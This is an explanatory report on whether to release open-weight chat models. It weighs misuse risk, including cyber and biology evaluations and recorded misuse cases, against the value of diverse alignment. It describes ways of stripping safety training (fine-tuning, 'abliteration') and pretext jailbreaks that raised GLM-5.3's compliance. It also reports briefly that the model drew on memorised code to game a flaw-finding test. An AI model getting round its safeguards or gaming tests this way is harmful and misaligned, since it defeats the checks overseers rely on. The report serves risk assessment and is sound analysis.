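# Releasing the weights of aligned chat models: misuse risk and the value of diverse alignment

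## What is released with an open-weight chat model, and why can it not be taken back?

An open-weight chat model is an AI model that answers questions and follows instructions in conversation, and whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Meta, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published such models. Most of the strongest models, including Anthropic's Claude models, are closed, so users can reach them only through an interface the developer controls.

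After finishing a chat model, including its training to refuse harmful requests, a developer has to decide whether to release the weights. It can withhold them and release them later, but it cannot recall weights that other people have already copied.

### From weights to assistant

A language model converts text into numbers, then performs a long series of multiplications and additions to compute a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The program that does this is short. Nearly everything that distinguishes one model from another of the same design is in its weights, the values the program multiplies by. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each or 405 gigabytes at one byte each. Publishing the model means putting files of that size on a website.

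Developers produce the weights in two stages. They first train a base model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. In post-training, they show the model examples of good answers and then, in the most common method, ask people to pick the better of two answers. They use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as the raters would, and they adjust the chat model towards answers that score well. They also train the model to refuse some requests, using examples and comparisons in which declining counts as the better answer. The set of requests that developers train a model to decline is its refusal policy. The result is an aligned chat model, where "aligned" means that the developers aimed for alignment, whether or not they achieved it.

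Given the request "Write an email that gets bank customers to hand over their passwords," a base model continues the text with whatever would plausibly follow it on a page. That could be the email, but it could also be another exercise of the same sort, if the line resembles an item from a security course, or an annoyed reply from a forum reader. An aligned chat model will usually decline and may offer to explain how to recognise such emails.

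Post-training adjusts the model's existing weights so that it is likely to refuse a request for a scam email and unlikely to write one, but it does not necessarily erase the ability to write it. No separate component enforces the refusal that a developer could withhold, and anyone who has the weights can train them again in the opposite direction, often cheaply.

### The parts of a release

"Releasing the model" can mean several things, because a developer can publish or withhold each of the following on its own.

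| Component | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The model before post-training | Build an assistant with other methods or other values |
| Chat weights | The finished assistant | Run it, study its refusals, or remove them |
| Preference data | Pairs of answers with the raters' choices | See what the raters favoured; train another model on the same judgements |
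| Reward model | The model that scores answers | Check which behaviour the training rewarded |
| Training recipe | Code, settings, order of the stages, instructions to raters | Repeat the post-training, or change one step and compare |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during training | Find out when a behaviour appeared |

Developers release different combinations of these. In 2022 Anthropic published a large set of human preference comparisons but not the weights of the models it had trained on them. In 2023 Meta published the base and chat weights of Llama 2 but withheld its preference data and reward models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, releases more than other well-known developers, including the data, code and checkpoints for its OLMo models. These differences matter to anyone who hopes to learn from a variety of alignment methods, because outsiders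 who get only the chat weights see the result of a method and must guess at the method itself.

"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence to use, study, change and share it. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, extended the idea to AI, requiring developers to supply the weights, the code, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build something equivalent. Most open-weight chat models do not meet this standard. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, note that the field has not agreed on what "open source" means and often misuses the term. They also point out that code that depends on a company's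 internal libraries mostly cannot be run elsewhere, so even published code can be of little use.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, sorts open-weight models by licence into unrestricted ones, such as Z.ai's GLM-5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and ones with restricted use, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B. These restrictions are legal terms, which can deter a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect but don't stop an anonymous user from running the files.

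Someone who can download a model may also lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, even in its more compact form, needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers, and that DeepSeek V3 needs eight of the larger H200s, at about $256,000. This expense is a partial barrier to a lone amateur misusing the largest models, but anyone with a credit card can rent such chips by the hour. Developers also publish small models distilled from large ones (trained to imitate their outputs), and some of these small models run on a personal computer.

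### What the developer can no longer do

When a developer hosts a model, every request passes through a system the developer controls. The developer can run a second program that blocks dangerous requests or replies, monitor many conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal, and ban users. If someone finds a new way around the refusals, the developer can patch the model for all users at once. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than its tests suggested, the developer can withdraw it.

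A recent case shows both the value and the limits of these powers. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Hosting the model had not prevented the misuse, or at least not all of it, but it had allowed the company to find out and respond.

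Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control over every copy outside its hands. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, release permanently removes the options to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access and withdraw the model. The developer can still filter requests to the copy it hosts, publish a corrected version, and ask a platform such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, to take the old files down. None of these steps changes a copy on a private drive. Users can decline the corrected version, and those who want the unpatched behaviour will. The only safeguards included in the weights are those trained into them, chiefly the refusals, and AISI describes these as often easy to reverse.

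The same permanence is a large part of why people want open weights, and a developer cannot offer it while keeping the ability to withdraw the model. The developer of a hosted model can change or retire it at any time, even if a hospital or research group has built on it. A downloaded copy stays the same, and its users can run it without sending data outside their organization. AISI lists both among the benefits of open-weight models, along with safety research that requires access to the weights.

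What it can do is put time between the two steps. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, offered its model Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026 and scheduled the weights for July 27. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests from that interval, when the developer could still have acted on the results. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's counterpart in the United States.)

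### From GPT-2 to Llama

The argument about publishing weights is older than chat models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion weights, and declined to publish the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. The worry was about what the model could do at all, since it had no refusals to remove. OpenAI released a version with 124 million weights instead, followed by larger ones in May and August. It published the full model in November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This became the standard example of staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps, deciding anew at each one. Critics objected that delay accomplishes little when others can build the same thing, and two graduate students had published their own replication of the full model that August.

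For its next major model, GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights and sold access. In February 2023, Meta released the first LLaMA models, which were base models with up to 65 billion weights, but only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted the weights as a torrent, a file shared directly between users' computers. Meta sent takedown notices against some copies, but the rest kept circulating. In March, a group at Stanford turned the smallest LLaMA into a passable assistant named Alpaca for less than $600, which showed that people who had the weights could turn a base model into a chat model at little expense.

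In July 2023 Meta openly released Llama 2, including for commercial use, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for permission. Unlike Meta's earlier LLaMA release, this one included chat models with extensive safety training. The question of open release took its present form with Llama 2, because Meta was now distributing models trained to refuse certain requests together with everything a user needs to undo that training.

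### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a release matters depends partly on how capable the model is. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones differ by a factor of two or more. Most evaluators take the score of a leading open-weight model, look up when a closed model first reached that score, and count the months in between.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the organisation's studies, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The second figure covers the period from January 2026 and is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This average over several months is more reliable than any one comparison, because scores for single models are imprecise. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's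 Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, for example, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's central score of 158.2.

AISI measured only the ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it reported that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, where Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The upper figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI considers this comparison weaker evidence than the first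 because it rests on few such networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so its results may slightly understate their ability.

Other evaluators find longer lags. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks from several fields and placed it about 8 months behind the frontier, but the same model was 5 months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks. Much of the disagreement evidently comes from the choice of test. In October 2026, Barry applied Epoch's cyber index to the newer GLM-5.3 and found a lag of 6 to 7 months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), which makes it doubtful that the cyber gap is still narrowing.

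In the most recent count, dated December 3, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag depends on the date of the count. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, and the lag then grew daily because no new open model came out to shorten it. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

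The evidence seems to suggest a gap of three to eight months, with cyber skills towards the upper end. The gap could widen: Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests nine months for Chinese developers if American chip controls and new defences against distillation hold them back, though this is a projection from press reports, not a measurement. AISI sees the gap as time to prepare, when defenders can use the strongest closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

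### The two considerations

Releasing a chat model's weights lets anyone permanently remove its refusals, and the model may be only months behind the best. The developer has to weigh this risk against the benefit of giving researchers and users a model aligned in its own way. Some people argue that the field is safer with many differently aligned models than when everyone depends on a few.

The second argument relies on alignment diversity, which can mean three things. Models can differ in alignment method, meaning how their developers trained them to behave. They can differ in values and refusal policy, so that one declines requests another answers. They can also differ in how they fail, so that an attack that works on one does not work on another. Models that differ in one of these ways may not differ in the others. Two developers can use the same method to train opposite refusal policies,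 and the same attack can work on two models trained with different methods.

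## What misuse becomes possible once the weights are public?

Users can sometimes get a chat model to help with requests its developer trained it to refuse by giving a false pretext or wording the prompt oddly. This is called a jailbreak, and it can work on both hosted and downloaded models. People who have the weights can also alter them so that the model no longer refuses, which is called safeguard removal. Safeguard removal only has to be done once, while a jailbreak may need reworking for each new request. Whoever removes the safeguards can also post the altered model for others to use.

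### How much of the alignment survives

Researchers began removing refusals almost as soon as developers published models that had them. In October 2023, three months after Llama 2 came out, Lermen and colleagues reported that they had undone the safety training of its 70-billion-weight chat model with fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. This took a single graphics chip and cost less than $200. Refusals fell to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests, and the model did about as well as before on general tests. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues showed that refusals could be removed without fine-tuning. They found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on one pattern of internal activity, and that the models mostly complied once the researchers suppressed that pattern. Hobbyists call the technique "abliteration".

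Those models were weak by the standards of 2026. The best recent figures are for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026 with 320 billion weights and a licence that lets anyone use and change it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic published tests of the model on September 29. Its researchers removed the refusals with about 2,200 hours of chip time, worth about $4,400, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. On two public sets of harmful requests, refusals fell from more than 90% to about 3% and 2%. On a third set, the altered model still refused 12%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives a single refusal rate of 6%, about the average of the three, and 14% for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version.

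The altered model lost little ability, matching the original on science tests and scoring only a few percent lower on some of the cyber tests. According to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*, Anthropic's researchers had never used the technique before, which suggests that the work did not require specialists.

Most users would not have to pay the $4,400. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that several developers posted modified versions within days of the launch. Tom's Hardware finds Anthropic's discovery less surprising because such copies are common on Hugging Face, where people make them mainly for practice attacks in simulated environments. Running the altered model at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, as Tom's Hardware also points out, but a criminal group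 can rent the hardware, and the Flash version needs less of it.

This kind of tampering is sometimes possible even when the weights are private, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, has used such services to train GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini to answer harmful requests. But the developer can inspect the training examples and close the account or the service.

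### The safety gap

FAR.AI uses the term "safety gap" for the difference between what a model can do without its refusals and what it does with them. Its paper *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* measures this gap for hazardous chemistry in five Llama 3 chat models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights.

The researchers first gave each model multiple-choice questions about dangerous chemistry and recorded its accuracy, the share it got right. They then took the questions that a safety filter had classed as dangerous, rewrote them as open requests, and recorded compliance, the share of requests the model went along with. They did this for the original models and for copies whose refusals they had removed, by fine-tuning or by suppressing the activity linked to refusal. Multiplying the two shares gives what they call effective dangerous capability:

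effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is this product for the altered copy minus the same product for the original.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model answers 40% of the questions correctly and a large one 80%, and that both comply with 10% of requests as released and 95% once altered. The small model's effective dangerous capability (accuracy times compliance) rises from 0.04 to 0.38, a gap of 0.34, and the large one's rises from 0.08 to 0.76, a gap of 0.68. The refusals were equally strong and equally easy to remove in both models, so the large model's gap is wider only because it contains more knowledge.

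FAR.AI found this pattern in the Llama models. The original models tended to refuse, while the altered copies mostly complied. Because accuracy rose with size, the gap between their scores widened in larger models. A developer that tested only the finished assistant could therefore see low scores at every size and miss most of the capability it was about to release.

The measure is rough, because choosing the right answer from a list is easier than carrying out a synthesis, and guessing alone earns some points. The researchers tried only two methods of removal, with small datasets, so a more determined attacker might get more out of the same models. They also tested models from only one developer, and the pattern may not hold for models whose developers filtered hazardous material out of the training data, which is one defence developers can try to build into weights.

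### Cyberattacks: the tests of GLM-5.3

Evaluators have tested recent open-weight models most thoroughly on cyberattacks. An attacker needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a piece of software, and an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to do something the software's makers never intended, such as reading private files or running the attacker's code. Writing exploits has traditionally taken rare skill. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a main reason Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders was the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete chains of attack.

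Anthropic compared how well GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview build exploits, using two tests. The first, ExploitBench, is a public test from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On the second, an internal test of 100 tasks drawn from open-source software, GLM-5.3 took control of the program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6 all scored zero. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, six successes in 410 attempts and two in 100 tasks, could easily be chance, so the two models performed at about the same level on these tests.

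Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside GLM-5.3 in isolated environments. Over a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, the model found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Separately, the researchers gave the smaller Flash model public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. It combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. These sessions show how much time an expert can save, but a beginner might not have managed the same, because the researchers knew which targets were promising and could recognise a dead end.

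The last part of the study tested GLM-5.3's refusals. The model declined an openly malicious request, but complied 64% of the time when the researchers presented the request as an authorised security exercise. When they also controlled the opening of the model's reasoning, the rate was 92%. A copy with its refusals removed complied every time. ITmedia warns against treating these figures as a single success rate, since each belongs to a different condition. The 64% reflects weak refusal training, since anyone can invent a pretext on a hosted service too, but the 100% result required access to the weights.

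Anthropic sells access to closed models, and it used the study to argue that governments should test capable open-weight models independently. It chose the comparisons, and it also reported that Claude, with its safeguards on, resisted the same techniques, which outsiders will find hard to check. The choice of Mythos Preview matters as well, because Anthropic has since built a stronger model, Mythos 5. By Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026 as unverified, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. (These scores are higher than Anthropic's because ExploitBench also gives partial credit for steps towards an exploit, while Anthropic's figures count only complete ones.)

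The US government's evaluators, who did not have the same commercial interest, reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3's level. In a September 17 assessment described by Kumari, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date and placed it about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of cyber benchmarks. That estimate is consistent with GLM-5.3 nearly matching Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026. Some of the American models in CAISI's comparison were available only to vetted users, while anyone could download GLM-5.3. Barry estimates a somewhat longer lag for GLM-5.3, but this would not change the conclusion much.

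Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, gave GLM-5.3 a harder task. Its 13 scenarios, modelled on real incidents, require a model to carry out a series of dependent steps through a simulated network, choosing its own route and recovering when an approach fails. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, but the gap in results is large enough to suggest that GLM-5.3 is further behind in conducting a whole attack than in writing a single exploit.

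Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. In another test, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model had drawn on its memory of the code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the clean version can spot a planted flaw by comparison, but this would presumably not help it find a flaw that was always there. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this weakens such tests in general more than the comparison between open and closed models.

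Earlier tests show how fast open models have improved. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, earned 21% of the available points on ExploitBench, against 57% for Mythos Preview. It also solved 39% of a set of difficult security puzzles, against 70% for GPT-5.5. A few weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. In AISI's simulated corporate network, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help once someone had directed it and given it a way in.

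| Test | Open-weight model | Result | Comparison | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of points | GLM-5.2 | 21% | Mythos Preview 57%, GPT-5.5 41% | CAISI |
| ExploitBench, share of points | Kimi K3 | 32% | GLM-5.2 24% in the same assessment | UK AISI and CAISI |
| ExploitBench, attacker's code runs | Kimi K3 | 0 of 41 | Strongest models, 20 of 41 on average | UK AISI and CAISI |
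| ExploitBench, complete exploits | GLM-5.3 | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview 56 of 410 | Anthropic |
| 32-step attack on a company network | Kimi K3 | Step 17 on average | GLM-5.2 step 11, strongest US models step 28.5 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | GLM-5.3 | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra 9 of 10, different scenarios | Irregular |

Open models seem to have caught up sooner at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, describes tests by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 was roughly level with Claude at detecting vulnerabilities, in the same month that it was far behind on ExploitBench. Z.ai's figures show the same pattern for GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, while Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Defenders also benefit, since they can find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic says defenders using Mythos Preview found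 more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and it told the browser's maintainer about the flaws that GLM-5.3 found.

In most of these tests, the testers did not have to remove the model's refusals first. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building exploits step by step with software tools. Exploit development is a normal part of defensive security work, so a request for it need not look malicious, and a model trained to refuse malicious requests will often help. The safety gap on such tasks is close to zero because the models hardly refused them in the first place.

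For cyberattacks, the important difference between a downloaded model and a hosted one may be that the hosting company can use filters to catch exploit development, however the user describes it, and can limit access to vetted defenders.

### Biology

There is less evidence on biological weapons, and it is harder to interpret. In the cyber tests, a program either takes over the target or doesn't, and evaluators can safely run it in isolation. They can't safely run the equivalent test with a pathogen, so they measure knowledge, willingness to answer, or performance on harmless laboratory work.

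CAISI tested how readily GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison, but fewer than other Chinese models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but wrong protocol would have counted as a detailed response. The result therefore reflects the model's refusal policy and is little evidence of how much a would-be attacker could learn. CAISI also left the model's refusals in place, so its figures are a minimum for what a copy altered to remove them would answer.

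The evidence on knowledge comes mostly from closed models. In 2025 Götting and colleagues published a test of practical virology, with questions about problems at the laboratory bench. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22% of the questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. Open-weight models have since caught up with closed models of that period on general measures. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, eight months after o3. The best open models probably don't know much less virology than o3 did, although a general score cannot establish this. A malicious fine-tuning test, in which a developer trains its own model for harmful tasks before release, gives more direct evidence about a particular model.

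Knowledge may also matter less than practical skill. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025 and published in February 2026. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models for a set of harmless tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, the trial's main endpoint, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference well within chance.

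This is the best direct evidence that access to a chat model does not turn a novice into a competent virologist, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect, because the percentages correspond to only about four people who finished in one group and five in the other. Participants with AI models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a considerable help).

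The trial also used models from mid-2025, which open-weight models have since overtaken on general measures. Its participants were novices, so it did not measure how much a model would help a trained biologist who lacks one particular piece of expertise. Such a person might gain more from a model that answers every question. Repeating the trial with an altered copy of a 2026 open-weight model would help settle the matter, but nobody appears to have published such a trial.

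### Misuse on record

Everything so far describes what people could do with open models. The record of what criminals and governments have actually done with them is much less complete, and several of the best-known cases are ambiguous.

The clearest case of a group using a downloaded chat model with its refusals removed is CopyCop, a Russian influence operation that runs fake news sites aimed at audiences in North America and Europe. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop's operators, who had earlier written their articles with closed Western models, had switched to running versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own servers. Other people had altered these versions to stop refusing. After the switch, no company could cut off the operators' access to a model by closing their accounts. The switch did not necessarily make their propaganda more persuasive, and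 Recorded Future found that most of the sites drew few readers.

Intruders have also used open models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malicious software that attackers had emailed to government officials. The software prompted Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write commands that collected documents and details about the computer, and then ran them. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. The attackers did not need to remove the model's refusals, because each command looked like ordinary system administration. They relied on a copy of the model hosted by Hugging Face, which could have cut off their access.

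A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found the first ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for payment) to run on an AI model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. It later turned out that researchers at New York University had built it to show that it was possible. It was therefore a test, although some accounts still list it as an attack.

Reports have become more frequent in 2026 but not much more specific. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an attack on Taiwan's government that involved "open-source AI agents", which could mean either the model or the software that directs it, and does not name a model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how to get round GLM-5.2's refusals, though the AI-written exploits that researchers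 had seen in real use were still mostly poor. Criminals' interest is well documented, but there is little public evidence that they have used open models for the kind of work GLM-5.3 did in Anthropic's laboratory.

Fraud is probably the most common misuse and among the worst documented. In 2023 a seller on criminal forums began offering WormGPT, a chatbot for writing scam emails, and said he had built it on GPT-J, a small open-weight model. Researchers confirmed that it would write a convincing message pressing an employee to pay a false invoice, but they couldn't tell how many people had lost money to such messages. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer products sold under the same name and found that one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and the other on xAI's closed model Grok, with instructions that bypassed its refusals. Fraudsters will use whichever model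 is convenient, and models that have been public for years can easily write a scam email.

The best-documented harm involves image generators rather than chat models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, counted more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined the roughly 11,000 most likely to be criminal and judged nearly 3,000 of them illegal under British law. The people making them mostly used open image models on their own computers with the filters switched off, and some had fine-tuned the models on pictures of real children. Although this doesn't show what will happen with chat models, it does show that users will remove safeguards and share the results on a large scale when the hardware is affordable and the model can produce what they want.

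### How much misuse anyone can see

Known cases are a poor guide to how often people misuse downloaded models, because misuse is easier to document when the model is hosted. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. This is still one of the best-documented AI-run intrusions, and Anthropic could reconstruct it because Claude is a closed model and the requests had passed through Anthropic's own systems. If the group had used a private copy of an open model, the victims might have noticed the intrusion, but no company would have had a record of what the attackers asked the model to do.

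A simple count of public cases would therefore make open models look safer than they are, both on their own and compared with closed models, and nobody can calculate by how much.

Outsiders find out about the misuse of a downloaded model mainly through mistakes and chance. Attackers may leave a model's name or their instructions inside malicious software, as they did in the Ukrainian case, or they may advertise a product. Police may also seize a computer. Researchers can search the internet for private copies that their owners have left exposed. Two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, did this for most of 2025 and found about 175,000 computers running open models and accepting connections from anyone. They could read the standing instructions for about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harmful activity. In hundreds of cases someone had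 explicitly removed the safeguards. The search could not find models on secured computers, which is where a competent criminal would run them.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to exploit this lack of oversight. He argues that criminal groups already trade access to hacked networks and tools for attacking them, and that private copies of capable open models would let a few people manage teams of hacking agents with no provider watching. Published cases do not yet confirm his forecast about this market, and they would also be slow to refute it. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2, it cited the lack of strong evidence of misuse. The same lack of evidence would be less reassuring for a model as capable as GLM-5.3, because serious users would run it privately and the first sign of misuse might be an attack that no one could trace to a particular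 model.

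## How can a developer estimate the risk that one release adds?

Much of the harm that people could do with a newly published chat model may already be possible with other models. Developers who publish weights therefore often estimate the marginal risk of a release, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Marginal risk in this sense can be large.

### Where the framework comes from

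Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted the framework from computer security, where analysts set out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to protect. The framework has six steps. An analyst names the misuse and the likely attackers, estimates how much of the harm already happens without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the conclusion.

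Kapoor and colleagues checked against these steps seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. For example, open language models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. The gaps did not make the studies wrong, but did prevent them from showing on their own that open models had increased the risk.

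Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two kinds of misuse and reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automatically finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune an open image model on pictures of one person and run it on a laptop. This made such images much easier to produce than with Photoshop, and no company could block them.

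Kapoor and colleagues noted that their conclusion about vulnerabilities assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Two years later GLM-5.3 was writing working browser exploits, so an estimate of marginal risk can go out of date quickly. They also warned that the framework is not a complete guide to release decisions. It does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

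### Writing the calculation out

Kapoor and colleagues give no equation, but most of their steps fit into a simple one. For each kind of misuse:

added harm per year = attempts × (success rate with the new model − success rate with the best alternative) × harm per success − harm averted by defenders

Adding up the results for every kind of misuse gives the marginal risk of the release.

"Attempts" is the number of times a year people would try this kind of misuse. Nobody can measure it well, because the developer cannot see what people do with private copies. The equation also treats this number as fixed, but a release that makes an attack cheaper or easier may lead more people to try it. In that case, the analyst has to compare total successes with and without the release.

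The best alternative is whatever would help the attacker most if the developer withheld the weights, such as another open model with its refusals removed, a jailbroken closed model, or a textbook. Developers can measure the difference between the two success rates better than the other terms, because they can give both models the same test. But the tests are usually harmless stand-ins for the real task, so a model that scores 10 points higher may not make attacks succeed 10 points more often.

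The success rates also depend on who is attacking. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers often leave this vague, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare. It proposes that they describe the attacker before testing, including technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance.

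*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, points out that novices can also download copies that more skilled people have altered. An estimate of the risk from novices should therefore assume that they have the best altered copy anyone is likely to post.

For fraud or ransomware, past cases show roughly how much harm each successful attempt causes. For a deliberately caused pandemic, there is almost no evidence, and the possible harm ranges from a few deaths to many millions. The harm that defenders avert is also difficult to estimate, because prevented attacks leave little evidence and developers disagree about how much openness helps defenders. The estimate of averted harm should exclude any that defenders could have averted with other models.

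### If someone else would release an equal model anyway

Suppose a developer withholds its weights and another developer publishes an equally capable model six months later. From then on, attackers are about as well equipped as they would have been if the first developer had released its weights. On this reasoning, releasing the weights would bring the harm forward by six months, so the developer should count only half a year of added harm.

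The example below applies the equation and this adjustment to two kinds of misuse. All the numbers are invented.

| | Network intrusions | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 10 |
| Success rate with the best alternative | 4% | 0.1% |
| Success rate with the new model | 6% | 0.2% |
| Harm per success | $500,000 | $1 trillion |
| Harm averted by defenders per year | $12 million | $0 |
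| Added harm per year | $8 million | $10 billion |
| Added harm if an equal model appears in six months | $4 million | $5 billion |

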